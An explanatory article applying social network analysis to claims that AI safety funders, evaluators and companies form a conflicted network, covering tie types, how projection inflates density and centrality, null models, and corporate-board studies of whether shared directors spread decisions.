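# Network analysis of board interlocks, funding ties and co-authorship in AI safety

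## What is being mapped: people, organisations and the ties between them

Social network analysis is the study of relations among people or organisations. An analyst draws each person or organisation as a point and each relation as a line between two points, then asks what the pattern of lines explains. Sociologists have long used the method to study company boards, whose members often sit on several boards at once. Critics, journalists and some academics now use it to study AI safety, the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

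Much of the current interest in these ties comes from an accusation that the writer Kevin Bass posted on X in September 2026, in what he called an audit of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bass (2026) described an "Anthropic Network" that depends on a single source of money, the Anthropic stock that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put into his foundation. In Bass's account, that money pays for METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models, and for journalism that spreads fear of AI, which helps Anthropic win favourable regulation. He also wrote that the staff are all one community and "just shuffle between organizations." Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) that the post drew nearly five million views within days, and added that it had not checked the claims.

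Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes the same charge. It compares the field to what the group calls the censorship industry, and argues that "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" is using government ties and media pressure to become overseers of AI. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes the most careful version of the charge in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He charted the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluation groups, and staff move freely among all of them. He allows for a few exceptions, and says that he built the chart with a lot of help from AI and wants to hear about errors.

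Critics charge that one connected network funds, staffs, evaluates and lobbies for AI safety. The usual reply is that any small expert field looks like this. Few people can judge a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), most of them learned how inside or near the companies that build such models, and few donors cared about the subject early on. Even *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a hostile essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, concedes much of this, but it argues that AI safety differs from other small fields because its dominant funder has a link to the company that the funded groups evaluate most often.

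Overlap is common elsewhere. *Anticompetitive Directors*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, found that 18.2% of the pharmaceutical and biotech companies with the best board data had a director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor. The figure for software companies was 10.5%. This only partly supports the reply, because the article treats such overlap as a problem for competition, and sharing a director with a competitor is different from sharing one with an examiner.

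*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks) to the groups that ran them and the funders behind those groups. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Funding for the rest came from a small set of recurring sources and was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. This comparison does not test the "small field" reply, because hardly anybody thinks that donors allocate at random. A test would need the same count for other small fields.

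### The organisations that recur

OpenAI and Anthropic are at the centre of most maps. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, whose seven co-founders include the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, is its main rival in these disputes and in the market.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the legally separate foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grantmaker, is backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's share of all tracked AI safety funding at 30 to 40 percent. However, the essay's dollar figures are inconsistent. It gives $336 million first as the total for AI safety and later as the total for every cause.

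METR, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and Epoch AI are among the groups that receive money. METR tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk reports. MATS trains newcomers to safety research under established mentors and pays them stipends. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes data on trends in AI, such as the computing power used to train new models and their benchmark scores.

Nearly every map also mentions effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that urges people to give to the causes where each dollar seems to do the most good, judged by evidence and calculation. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) describes it as a social and intellectual movement as well, with a taste for empiricism and impartiality. (Transformer, a news site, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.) Dario Amodei has signed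 the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, but he and his sister have distanced themselves from the movement. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". Effective altruism is hard to map because it has no membership roll. Signing a pledge, attending a conference and taking a grant are different facts about a person, and two people who signed the same pledge may never have met.

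### Nodes, ties and interlocks

In network analysis the points are called nodes and the lines between them ties. *Network Analysis in the Social Sciences* (Borgatti, Mehra and colleagues, 2009) recounts an early example. In the autumn of 1932, fourteen girls ran away from the Hudson School for Girls in upstate New York within two weeks, about thirty times the normal rate. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and his collaborator Helen Jennings mapped the girls as nodes and the attraction between them as ties, with a plain line for mutual attraction and an arrow for one-way attraction. Moreno argued that a girl's place in this network, more than her personality, determined whether and when she ran. Critics of AI safety also infer behaviour from position in a network, and problems usually arise in that inference, since the nodes and ties are mostly a matter of public record.

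The tie between organisations that sociologists have studied most is the board interlock, in which one person holds a director's or senior post in both. Fischer's note in *The Journal of Corporation Law* uses a broader definition, which counts an interlock whenever a person affiliated with one organisation sits on the board of another. Affiliation could include being an adviser or a fellow, so this definition yields many more ties from the same set of biographies.

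Two organisations have a direct interlock when one person sits on both their boards. They have an indirect interlock when a director of one and a director of the other both sit on the board of a third organisation. For example, if a director of an AI company and a director of an evaluator both serve on a university's board, the company and the evaluator have an indirect interlock through the university, even though they share no directors.

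In *Social Network Analysis*, Mizruchi (1994) reports from his own study of large American manufacturing firms that pairs with indirect interlocks were more likely to give money to the same political candidates. The association was stronger than for pairs with a director in common. He tentatively suggests that two firms with several third parties in common hear the same things from the same people.

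### Seven kinds of tie

Maps of AI safety tend to draw every relation as the same line. At least seven different relations hide under it.

Board seats are the classic tie between organisations. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board, and Bak-Coleman points out that he was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Under a strict definition this is not an interlock, because he was an adviser to Transluce, not a director, and no longer holds that role.

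The power to appoint directors is rarer and is stronger evidence of control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect members of Anthropic's board.

Shareholding ties an owner to a company. In November 2026 OpenAI named the start-up Goodfire as one of the outside assessors it would embed within OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, noticed that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so a competitor of OpenAI may own part of OpenAI's assessor. He adds that the announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

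The date of a grant matters as much as its amount. Open Philanthropy's database lists about $25 million in grants to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, over the years. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The tax filing does not name the donors who stopped giving, but a map that adds up all past grants would still show a thick line to Redwood in 2024, when it took in almost nothing.

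Employment ties two organisations when a person moves between them. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, among others. Bak-Coleman also cites an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company. METR disclosed the talks, which would not have appeared in employment records.

A co-authored paper links its authors to each other and often to their funders. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, acknowledges MATS stipends for two of its authors, Leon Staufer and Mick Yang. An analyst can use this one paper to record a co-authorship tie between Staufer and Yang and a funding tie from MATS to each of them.

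Personal relationships are the hardest to record because most friendships are not public. Some relationships are, such as Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared office that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure in its criticism of METR.

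These ties differ in whether they point one way and whether they come in amounts:

| Tie | Direction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | From person to board; the resulting interlock has none unless one post is clearly the person's main job | Number of directors in common |
| Power to appoint | From appointer to board | Seats, out of the total |
| Shareholding | From owner to company | Percentage or market value, often undisclosed |
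| Grant | From giver to recipient | Money, over a stated period |
| Employment | From old employer to new one | Usually none, though length of service is possible |
| Joint paper | None | Number of papers together |
| Personal relationship | None for a marriage; friendship can run one way | Rarely any record |

Turning a table of this sort into a picture tends to remove the direction and amount of each tie. A $5,000 grant and a $25 million grant become the same line, and an arrow from funder to evaluator becomes an association that a reader can interpret in either direction. Any score calculated from the picture, such as density (the share of possible ties that exist) or centrality (how prominent a node's position is), also leaves out this information.

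### Contact, shared outlook and coordination

Borgatti and colleagues sort ties into similarities, social relations, interactions and flows. A grant is a flow, a joint paper comes out of an interaction, and a marriage is a social relation. Two people who hold the same opinion about AI have a similarity, even if they have no other tie. Borgatti and colleagues describe much of social network research as an attempt to work out how these kinds of tie affect each other. Critics of AI safety usually start with flows and social relations and conclude that the people involved share beliefs or act together.

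The weakest level is contact, meaning that two parties had a channel between them, or at least an occasion to meet. Evidence of contact is a record that names both parties and gives dates, with proof that the relation was active at the time in question. Some ties do not reach even this level. For example, an investor who holds shares through a fund may never speak to anyone at the company.

Contact is weak evidence, but it can be enough when the question is whether an evaluator is independent. The test in METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would trust the assessment less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes it a condition of independence that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Neither test requires proof that anyone's judgement was affected. Auditors in other industries work under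 similar rules, so a critic who shows only that a tie exists may already have made a fair point about who should do the evaluating.

Saying that connected parties share an outlook is a bigger claim. It means that they think alike on the matter in dispute, and more alike than people outside the network do. Biographies and tax filings cannot establish this. It requires a comparison group and evidence of belief that is independent of the ties, such as survey answers, published positions or verdicts.

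Ties between a rater and the companies it rates can be hard to interpret, as the case of SaferAI shows. SaferAI is a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round and sits on Anthropic's board as an observer, and that an Anthropic researcher advises on the ratings method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has downgraded it three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The ranking is consistent with favouritism, but equally consistent with Anthropic doing better than its rivals, and the downgrades are hard to reconcile with simple favouritism.

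When connected parties do agree, they may have formed the tie because they were already alike (selection), or contact may have changed someone's mind (influence). Borgatti and colleagues describe another possibility, adaptation, in which two nodes become alike because they face the same environment. In their example, two people whom everyone asks for advice both come to hate the telephone, without either influencing the other. Similarly, two evaluators who depend on the same companies for access to models could each adopt a cautious tone independently.

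The strongest claim is that the parties coordinate, meaning that they deliberately adjust their actions to one another. Political scientists who study lobbying distinguish coordination from agreement. *Advocacy Coalitions*, a textbook chapter, quotes Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's definition of an advocacy coalition as people who share a belief system and also show "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity". The best evidence of coordination is direct, such as a joint plan, messages that divide up the work, or testimony from a participant. Acting alike at the same time is weaker evidence, since Mizruchi's manufacturers could have backed the same candidates without discussing it. Parties can also coordinate without a shared outlook, as when rival firms fix prices.

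*The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination* (Kammerer and Ingold, 2025) measured outlook and coordination separately in Swiss climate policy at three points between 2004 and 2022. It used surveys and texts to code the beliefs of parties, companies, campaign groups and others, and surveys in which the organisations named their close collaborators. A statistical model then estimated how each network changed the other over time. Organisations chose partners who already agreed with them, and partners also came to agree more. The two processes reinforced each other, and the study could not establish which came first. Self-reported collaboration is itself a proxy for coordination, but a much closer one than a shared director or a shared funder.

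Bass's charge moves between these levels. The Moskovitz stock and the staff moves are evidence of contact at most. His "ideological monoculture" is a claim about shared outlook, and to support it he would need to show what people in the network believe and how that differs from what comparable experts outside it believe. He also says there is a feedback loop that nobody can switch off. That loop would run on incentives even if nobody agreed on anything. Testing for it would require evidence that evaluators' verdicts or grantmakers' choices shifted as Anthropic's share price rose, which a chart of who is connected to whom does not show.

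## How density and centrality are calculated, and what inflates them

The usual measures of a network are density and centrality. Both depend heavily on the analyst's earlier decision to convert people and grants into lines between organisations, though critics can easily read either one as a measure of how closely a group works together. A network of six organisations shows most of the problems this causes and is small enough to check by hand.

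### Six organisations and two people

This example has six organisations, A to F. One person, X, sits on the boards of A, B, C and D. Another, Y, sits on the boards of D and E. Nobody on F's board sits on any of the other boards.

This is a two-mode network, because it has two kinds of node (people and boards) and every tie runs from a person to a board. It has six ties, one for each seat that X and Y hold, leaving aside directors with only one seat, who link no boards. To see how the organisations are connected, the analyst makes a projection by dropping the people and drawing a line between any two organisations that share a director. X's four seats become six lines (A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D), and Y's two seats become one line, D–E.

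A group of n organisations contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If m of those pairs have a tie, then

density = m ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Six organisations make 15 pairs, and 7 of those pairs have a tie, so the density is 7/15, or 0.47. If X resigns from all four boards, the six ties that X created disappear. Only D–E remains, and the density falls to 1/15, or 0.07.

Density also depends on where the network's boundary is drawn. F has no ties, so someone mapping the network outwards from X's biography would never find it. Without F there are only 10 possible pairs, and the density rises from 0.47 to 0.70 even though no board memberships have changed.

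Analysts also like to measure transitivity, which network scientists often call the clustering coefficient. It is the share of connected triples that close into triangles. A connected triple is a set of three nodes in which one has a tie to both of the others, and it closes if those two also have a tie to each other. Each triangle contains three such triples, one centred on each corner, so

transitivity = 3 × triangles ÷ connected triples

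The projection has 4 triangles (ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD) and 15 connected triples, which gives 3 × 4/15, or 0.8. The figure is this high because one person holds seats at A, B, C and D. In a friendship network, it would suggest that people keep introducing their friends to each other, but here A and B may never have had any dealings.

### From a busy director to a large funder

When an analyst projects the network onto organisations, a person or funder linked to n organisations creates n(n − 1)/2 ties among them. Four board seats give 6 ties, ten give 45, and a funder with 50 grantees gives 1,225. In a map of 100 organisations, which has 4,950 possible pairs, that funder alone would produce a density of about 0.25.

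An analyst could instead put the funder on the chart as a node and draw each grant as a line. The result looks very different:

| | Funder shown as a node | Funder removed by projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 51 | 50 |
| Ties | 50 | 1,225 |
| Density | 0.04 | 1 |
| Transitivity | 0 | 1 |

Both columns describe the same 50 grants. The left column shows many organisations that depend on one donor and have no recorded ties to each other, while the right column shows every organisation tied to every other. A critic who says that the field depends too much on one donor needs the left column, because it shows the donor. The ties in the right column show only that the grantees share a donor, though they may seem to support the bigger charge that the grantees form a tight group.

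The same inflation affects any list of names. A fellowship with 30 fellows yields 435 ties between people, and an open letter with 200 signatories yields 19,900.

### Why large networks look sparse

Density also depends on network size. If the average node has z ties in a network of n nodes, the density is z/(n − 1). The number of possible partners grows with the network, but the number of relations anyone can keep up grows much more slowly, if at all. *Random graph models of social networks* (Newman, Watts and Strogatz, 2002) points out that being a company director takes continual work, which may limit how many directorships one person can hold.

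Conyon and Muldoon (2007), in *Ownership and Control*, studied 2,055 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange in 2000. The average board shared a director with 5.7 others, giving a density of about 0.003. If 40 AI safety organisations had the same average number of ties, their density would be 0.15, about fifty times higher. Comparing the two densities directly would make AI safety look far more closely connected than British business, even though the average organisation in each had the same number of ties.

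Most of a very sparse network can still be connected. In the British data, chains of shared directors linked 1,592 of the 2,055 boards into one group, even though at least three-quarters of the directors sat on only one board. Chu and Davis (2016) describe the same pattern among large American corporations throughout the twentieth century, when a few dozen people with many seats kept the network connected. In 1904, 90.9% of large corporations were within three steps of the most central board.

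In theory, a few ties per node are enough to connect most of a large random network. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001) gives the standard result for ties that fall entirely at random. Once the average number of ties per node, z, exceeds one, a single "giant component" appears, and the share S of nodes inside it satisfies S = 1 − e^(−zS). S is about 0.80 when z is 2 and about 0.94 when z is 3.

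The charge that AI safety is one connected network is probably true but not very informative, since the same would be true of almost any field in which people each have a few outside ties. Newman and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes partly from what researchers choose to study, because people may rarely think to draw a network that is not heavily interconnected.

### Three ways to be central

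Different centrality measures rank the same nodes differently more often than readers of network charts might expect. Degree, the simplest, is the number of ties a node has. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between pairs of other nodes run through the node. If a pair has several equally short paths, each counts as a fraction. Eigenvector centrality gives each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. A computer can find these scores by starting every node at 1, replacing each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the scores settle.

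In the six-organisation network, D has a betweenness of 3, because the shortest paths from A, B and C to E all run through it. The other five organisations have 0, so A, which has three ties, scores the same as F, which has none.

The rankings come apart if one more person joins. Suppose that Z sits on the boards of E and a seventh organisation, G:

| Organisation | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector (D = 1) |
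|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 6 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C (each) | 3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 0.36 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

E has fewer ties than A, and its neighbours are much less well connected, so it ranks below A on degree and eigenvector centrality. But E ranks well above A on betweenness because it is G's only route to the rest of the network. Both rankings are valid. Betweenness helps identify brokers that could pass on or hold back information between two groups. Degree and eigenvector centrality identify organisations with many ties or well-connected neighbours. X's board seats supply all of A, B and C's ties, which raises their scores on both of these measures.

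Projection also distorts centrality scores. In the 50-grant example, the funder has a betweenness of 1,225 when it is included in the network, because it lies between every pair of grantees. After projection, every grantee has a betweenness of zero, and the funder has no score because it is no longer in the network. An author who reports that an organisation is "the most central in AI safety" should therefore say which centrality score they used and which version of the network they calculated it on.

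### What chance alone would produce

A transitivity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a value expected by chance to compare it with. Analysts estimate that value using a null model, a randomised network that keeps some features of the real one. The estimate depends on which features they keep.

The crudest null model for the six organisations fixes only the number of ties and places seven lines at random over the 15 pairs. If two of the lines connect three organisations, the other five are spread at random over the remaining 13 pairs, so the probability that the third side of the triangle exists is 5/13, or 0.38. Compared with that, a clustering coefficient of 0.8 makes the organisations look tightly knit.

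A stricter, degree-preserving null model fixes how many seats each person holds and how many each board has, and shuffles only who sits where. D has two of the six seats, and X and Y are the only people available, so both must sit on D. X's other three seats go to three of A, B, C and E, and Y takes the one left. All four possible arrangements give 7 ties, a density of 0.47 and a transitivity of 0.8, so the apparent clique contains no information beyond the seat counts.

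Newman, Strogatz and Watts ran the same kind of test on real boards. They used data for 914 companies in the 1999 Fortune 1000, the thousand American companies with the highest revenues. The nodes are directors, and two directors have a tie if they sit on a board together. The null model kept the size of every board and the number of seats each director held, and otherwise matched directors to boards at random. The calculation needs both the board sizes and the seat counts. It gave a predicted clustering coefficient of 0.590, and the actual figure was 0.588.

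Ties within boards help explain the agreement. Most of these boards had around ten members, and a board of ten creates 45 ties and 120 triangles among its own directors. Because most directors sit on one board, most connected triples lie within a single board, where all three directors are automatically tied to one another. Newman and colleagues work out a simplified case in which seats per person and people per board vary at random around their averages. The expected clustering is then 1/(μ + 1), where μ is the average number of seats per person. If people hold 1.5 seats on average, this is 0.4, whatever the size of the boards.

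They applied the same method to film actors, who have a tie if they appeared in the same film, and to scientists who wrote papers together:

| Network | Clustering predicted | Clustering found | Average number of partners predicted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | 0.590 | 0.588 | 14.53 | 14.44 |
| Film actors | 0.084 | 0.199 | 125.6 | 113.4 |
| Physicists | 0.192 | 0.452 | 16.74 | 9.27 |
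| Biomedical scientists | 0.042 | 0.088 | 18.02 | 16.93 |

Directors have the highest clustering in the table, but theirs is the only figure that chance explains. Actors and scientists cluster more than twice as much as the null model predicts. Newman and colleagues suggest that scientists may introduce their collaborators to one another, and that physicists have far fewer partners than predicted because they keep writing with the same people. Someone who looked only at the raw figures would take directors to be the closed group and miss the physicists.

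The null model matches the data for directors almost perfectly, but it fits the data for boards clearly worse. When Newman and colleagues counted how many other boards each board shared a director with, they found more boards with very few interlocks, and more with very many, than the model predicted. They traced this to a tendency for busy directors to sit with other busy directors, which is real structure that the seat counts do not explain.

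Conyon and Muldoon (2005), in *The Small World Network Structure of Boards of Directors*, reached much the same conclusions for the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Clustering was no higher and paths were no shorter than in randomly assembled board networks with similar statistics. Directors with many seats again tended to sit on boards with other directors who held many seats.

Two years later Conyon and Muldoon reported that British boards were "clubby" after all, because they had added a second null model. The earlier model gave an expected clustering of 0.327, which they read as broadly agreeing with the actual 0.376, but it gives only an average, with no range around it. So they also generated 500 random networks with a method from the mathematicians Fan Chung and Linyuan Lu, in which a director's chance of joining a board is the director's number of seats times the board's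 number of seats, divided by all the seats in the network. In a network of 15 seats, a director with two seats would join a four-member board with probability 8/15. The simulated clustering was around 0.2, far below the real figure.

The second comparison is somewhat suspect. In the simulated networks, the average board had between 11 and 13 interlocks, about twice the real 5.7, probably because the simulation matches each director's number of seats only on average. A director who really has one seat will have none in some runs and two or three in others, and every extra seat creates interlocks that the real network lacks. The effect is large because the great majority of directors have one seat. The modest excess over the earlier model, 0.376 against 0.327, is probably the better guide.

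Robins and Alexander (2004) explain in *Small Worlds Among Interlocking Directors* that direct comparison of director networks often fails because the networks differ in size and density. They therefore compare each real two-mode network with random ones that obey the same constraints. Broadstreet's *The Small World of Corporations and the Corporate Elite in American History* applies their approach to historical American companies. It fixes the total numbers of people, companies and ties, and requires every node to have at least one tie. This is looser than fixing the number of seats each person holds, so an unusually busy director could make the real network look special under this test but ordinary under the stricter one.

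### When the null model assumes away the complaint

A degree-preserving null model treats X's four seats or one funder's 50 grantees as given, so it can only test whether anything else is unusual. Critics can fairly reply that it cannot address the complaint that one funder has 50 grantees.

A different null model can test whether chance explains the concentration of seats. *The Small Core of the German Corporate Board Network* compares the number of seats that each person holds with a random benchmark. The deviations span several orders of magnitude, and the directors behind them form a small core with dense ties to each other. People with one seat were very unlikely to get a second, but further seats became increasingly likely after that. This is consistent with Conyon and Muldoon's result for Germany. Seats were concentrated among few people more than chance can explain, and given that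 concentration, the clustering was about what one would expect.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* addressed the same sort of question as the German study by comparing the concentration of evaluation funding with chance allocation. Its finding supports a claim about concentration, but does not show that evaluators that share a funder have closer relations with each other than their funding implies. Showing that would require the other kind of test.

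### How to report the scores

Four habits remove most of the inflation, and none of them needs more data than the mapmaker already has.

The most useful remedy is to keep the two-mode data. *Network analysis of 2-mode data* (Borgatti and Everett, 1997) shows how to draw such networks and analyse their clustering and centrality with the methods otherwise applied after projection. One two-mode version of transitivity counts a triple only if two different people make its two ties, and treats it as closed only if a third person joins the ends. On that definition the six-organisation network has three triples (A–D–E, B–D–E and C–D–E), none of them closed, so its transitivity falls from 0.8 to 0. If projection is unavoidable, weighting the ties can preserve some of the information it discards. *Ranking the Importance of Boards of Directors* (Conyon and Muldoon, 2006) converts its two-mode data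 into weighted, directed networks, then ranks American and British firms with PageRank, a relative of eigenvector centrality. Co-authorship studies also weight ties, for instance by the number of joint papers.

The analyst should also test against a null model that preserves degrees, and say so, because a result that stands out only against a cruder model may just reflect one person with many ties. Publishing the range of simulated values along with their average helps readers judge whether a large gap could be due to chance. No null model can correct for ties missing from the public record.

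Each kind of tie needs its own density and centrality scores. In the British data, the average firm was tied to 5.7 others through shared directors and to about 121 others through shared shareholders with stakes above 3%. One shareholder had stakes that large in 184 firms, which is enough to create 16,836 ties, about a seventh of the total. Anyone who drew both relations as the same line would probably describe the result as a chart of the corporate elite, even though more than nine in ten lines came from shareholders. A map of AI safety that merges grants with board seats can mislead in the same way, because the ties projected from a large funder's grants will far outnumber all the others.

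Finally, the analyst should report each result again with the largest node removed, and should remove it before projecting. In the projected network of the six organisations, the largest node is D. Deleting D still leaves A, B and C in a triangle, because X, who created the triangle, does not appear in the projection. Deleting X before projecting removes the triangle and leaves one tie.

Conyon and Muldoon tried something like this by removing banks, other financial institutions and investment trusts, which reduced their network from 2,055 firms to 1,398. The average number of interlocks per firm fell from 5.7 to 3.8, and the share of boards in the main connected group fell from 77% to 54%. Density hardly changed, staying at about 0.003, because the number of firms fell along with the average number of interlocks, so an analyst who looked only at density would have missed these changes. As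 they acknowledge, a proper test would also delete the same number of firms at random, since removing a third of the firms from any network will leave the rest with fewer ties.

In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is the obvious organisation to remove. If the network split into disconnected parts without it, that would support critics who say the field depends on one source of money, and weaken the claim that its organisations are connected in many overlapping ways.

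## Corporate boards: does a shared director spread behaviour?

Density and centrality do not show whether a shared director changes what organisations do. Until the 1980s, sociologists who studied companies mostly assumed that one does. They then began to trace how interlocks affected particular decisions, such as how a firm defends itself against a takeover. Critics of AI safety often claim that opinions and practices pass between organisations through the people they share, and this research is the nearest thing to a test of that claim.

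Among large American companies, a shared director seems to spread some decisions. The effect is small for any one pair of firms, and it is hard to separate from other reasons firms act alike.

### Why boards share directors

The effect of a tie depends partly on why it exists. *What Do Interlocks Do?* (Mizruchi, 1996) reviews competing explanations of both the causes and the effects of interlocks. One explanation is co-optation, in which a company offers a board seat to an executive of an organisation it depends on, such as a bank that lends to it, in the hope of better treatment. Another is monitoring, in which the bank asks for the seat so that it can watch its borrower. A list of directors looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the company gained influence over the bank or the bank over the company.

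Other explanations concern the directors. The sociologist Michael Useem argued in 1984 that interlocks helped hold a business elite together. He described an "inner circle" of directors with many board seats who knew each other, sponsored promising newcomers for further seats and nudged them towards suitable political views. A more mundane explanation is that directors want pay, prestige and contacts, while companies want experienced people whose names reassure investors. Two firms that appoint the same well-known person for these reasons may have no dealings with each other.

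Ownership can also produce interlocks. Auvray and Brossard (2013), in *French connection*, compared the networks of shareholdings and shared directors among large French listed companies. The ownership ties came first, and they explained the shared directors even when the stakes were as small as 1%. Auvray and Brossard also tried to distinguish monitoring from control, reasoning that one director is enough to gather information, so a shareholder that shares several directors with a company probably wants a say in its decisions. Someone with only the list of directors could credit a director with influence that comes from a shareholder.

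### Poison pills, acquisitions and political donations

The best-known study of how interlocks spread a practice is Gerald Davis's (1991), which tracked the adoption of poison pills in the Fortune 500 during the 1980s. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder builds up a large stake, which makes a takeover much more expensive. Chu and Davis, in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, report that the best predictor of adoption was the number of interlocks a company had with companies that had already adopted a pill. One such tie raised the rate of adoption by about 60% and three more than doubled it. The effect peaked at six ties, which multiplied the rate by about 2.5. Davis's model also controlled for each company's total number of interlocks, so the result is not just due to well-connected companies adopting pills sooner.

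Pamela Haunschild (1993) found a similar pattern in acquisitions. She studied 327 American firms during the 1980s and found that they imitated the acquisitions of companies whose boards their executives sat on.

Val Burris (2005) studied political donations, which bear more directly on the claim that connected people share an outlook. He calculated the percentage of contributions that each of 761 executives gave to the Republican Party in 1980. Any two executives differed by 34 percentage points on average, while two who sat on the same board differed by 24. Serving on a board together was much more strongly associated with similar giving than working in the same industry or state. But executives who shared a board still differed considerably, since a 24-point gap is the difference between one who gives 70% to Republicans and one who gives 46%.

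### What resemblance cannot show

All three studies found that connected firms or people resemble each other. Influence could explain this, but so could selection or a shared environment. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1993 that an analyst who knows only who belongs to a group and how its members behave may be unable to tell these explanations apart.

Two companies that share a director may both adopt a poison pill for several reasons. The director may have recommended it to the second company after seeing it at the first (influence). The second company may already have wanted a pill and recruited a director who had experience of one (selection). Or corporate raiders may have threatened both companies, whose lawyers gave the same advice (a common shock). Davis counted only ties to companies that had already adopted a pill, which rules out the later adopter having influenced the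 earlier one. It does not rule out selection or common shocks, since some companies will face a threat, or decide to act on it, sooner than others.

Economists cannot assign directors to boards at random, so they look for events that make or break an interlock for reasons unrelated to what the companies are about to do. Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, counts only two earlier studies that used such events to identify causal effects of interlocks. One used changes in state laws on shareholder lawsuits, and the other used clashes between the dates of companies' annual meetings, which make it difficult for one person to serve on both boards.

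### Directors who turn 72

Shi's paper, written at Columbia University for the academic job market, studies interlocks that end because a director reaches a mandatory retirement age. Many American companies set such an age, usually 70, 72 or 75. In 2023, 69% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had one. Because the director's birthday determines when the interlock ends, the timing is unrelated to whether the two companies were about to make the same decision.

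Shi studied eight actions that boards control, using data on listed American companies outside finance and utilities from 1994 to 2023. Four concern dividends: starting them, ending them, and raising or cutting them by at least 20%. The others are issuing new shares, buying back shares, splitting shares, and merging them (a reverse split).

Shi first made a simpler comparison. When one company in an interlocked pair took an action, Shi matched its partner with a company in the same industry that had a similar market value and had also not taken that action in the previous two years. After one company started a dividend, its partner's chance of starting one was 0.13 percentage points higher than the matched company's in each of the next 16 quarters. This is about 40% above the usual rate, or about two extra companies in every hundred over four years. Large dividend increases and forward splits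 also spread, but the other five actions showed no clear effect.

Matching on industry and size doesn't rule out selection, so Shi turned to retirement rules, comparing 39,951 pairs of companies that shared exactly one director in the quarters before and after that director turned 72. Shi used the same age for every company because boards sometimes change their own rules to keep someone. Boeing, for example, raised its limit from 65 to 70 in 2021 to retain its chief executive.

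Turning 72 lowered the probability that the interlock was still in place by 9.46 percentage points. The method, called instrumental variables, divides the change in copying at that age by the change in interlocks. Mirrored dividend initiations fell by about 0.026 points, and 0.026 ÷ 0.0946 gives the estimated effect of an active interlock, 0.27 points. Shi's estimates for all eight actions are:

| Action | Chance that a pair mirrors it in an average quarter | Estimated effect of a shared director, in percentage points | Statistical significance |
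|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dividend | 0.05% | 0.27 | 1% level |
| Ending a dividend | 0.03% | 0.04 | None |
| Large dividend increase | 0.6% | 1.01 | 10% level |
| Large dividend cut | 0.1% | 0.25 | None |
| Issuing new shares | 0.7% | 0.64 | 10% level |
| Buying back shares | 1.6% | 0.17 | None |
| Forward split | 0.2% | 1.07 | 1% level |
| Reverse split | 0.05% | 0.05 | None |

The pattern is plausible because boards have more freedom to choose the actions that did spread. Companies usually do reverse splits to keep their share price above the stock exchange's minimum, and Shi suggests that buybacks depend more on a company's cash than on its peers.

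The size of the estimates is harder to accept. About half of the quarters in the data come from pairs with an active interlock. If every interlock raised the chance of a mirrored dividend initiation by 0.27 percentage points, the average chance across all quarters would be at least 0.13%, but it is 0.05%. The estimate therefore cannot describe the typical pair. It applies only to pairs whose interlock ends because the director reaches 72, and copying may be unusually strong between them. The estimate could also be too high. It divides the change in mirrored initiations when a director crosses 72 by the share of interlocks this breaks, which is less than a tenth. If ageing affects the outcome in any other way, the division magnifies that error more than tenfold.

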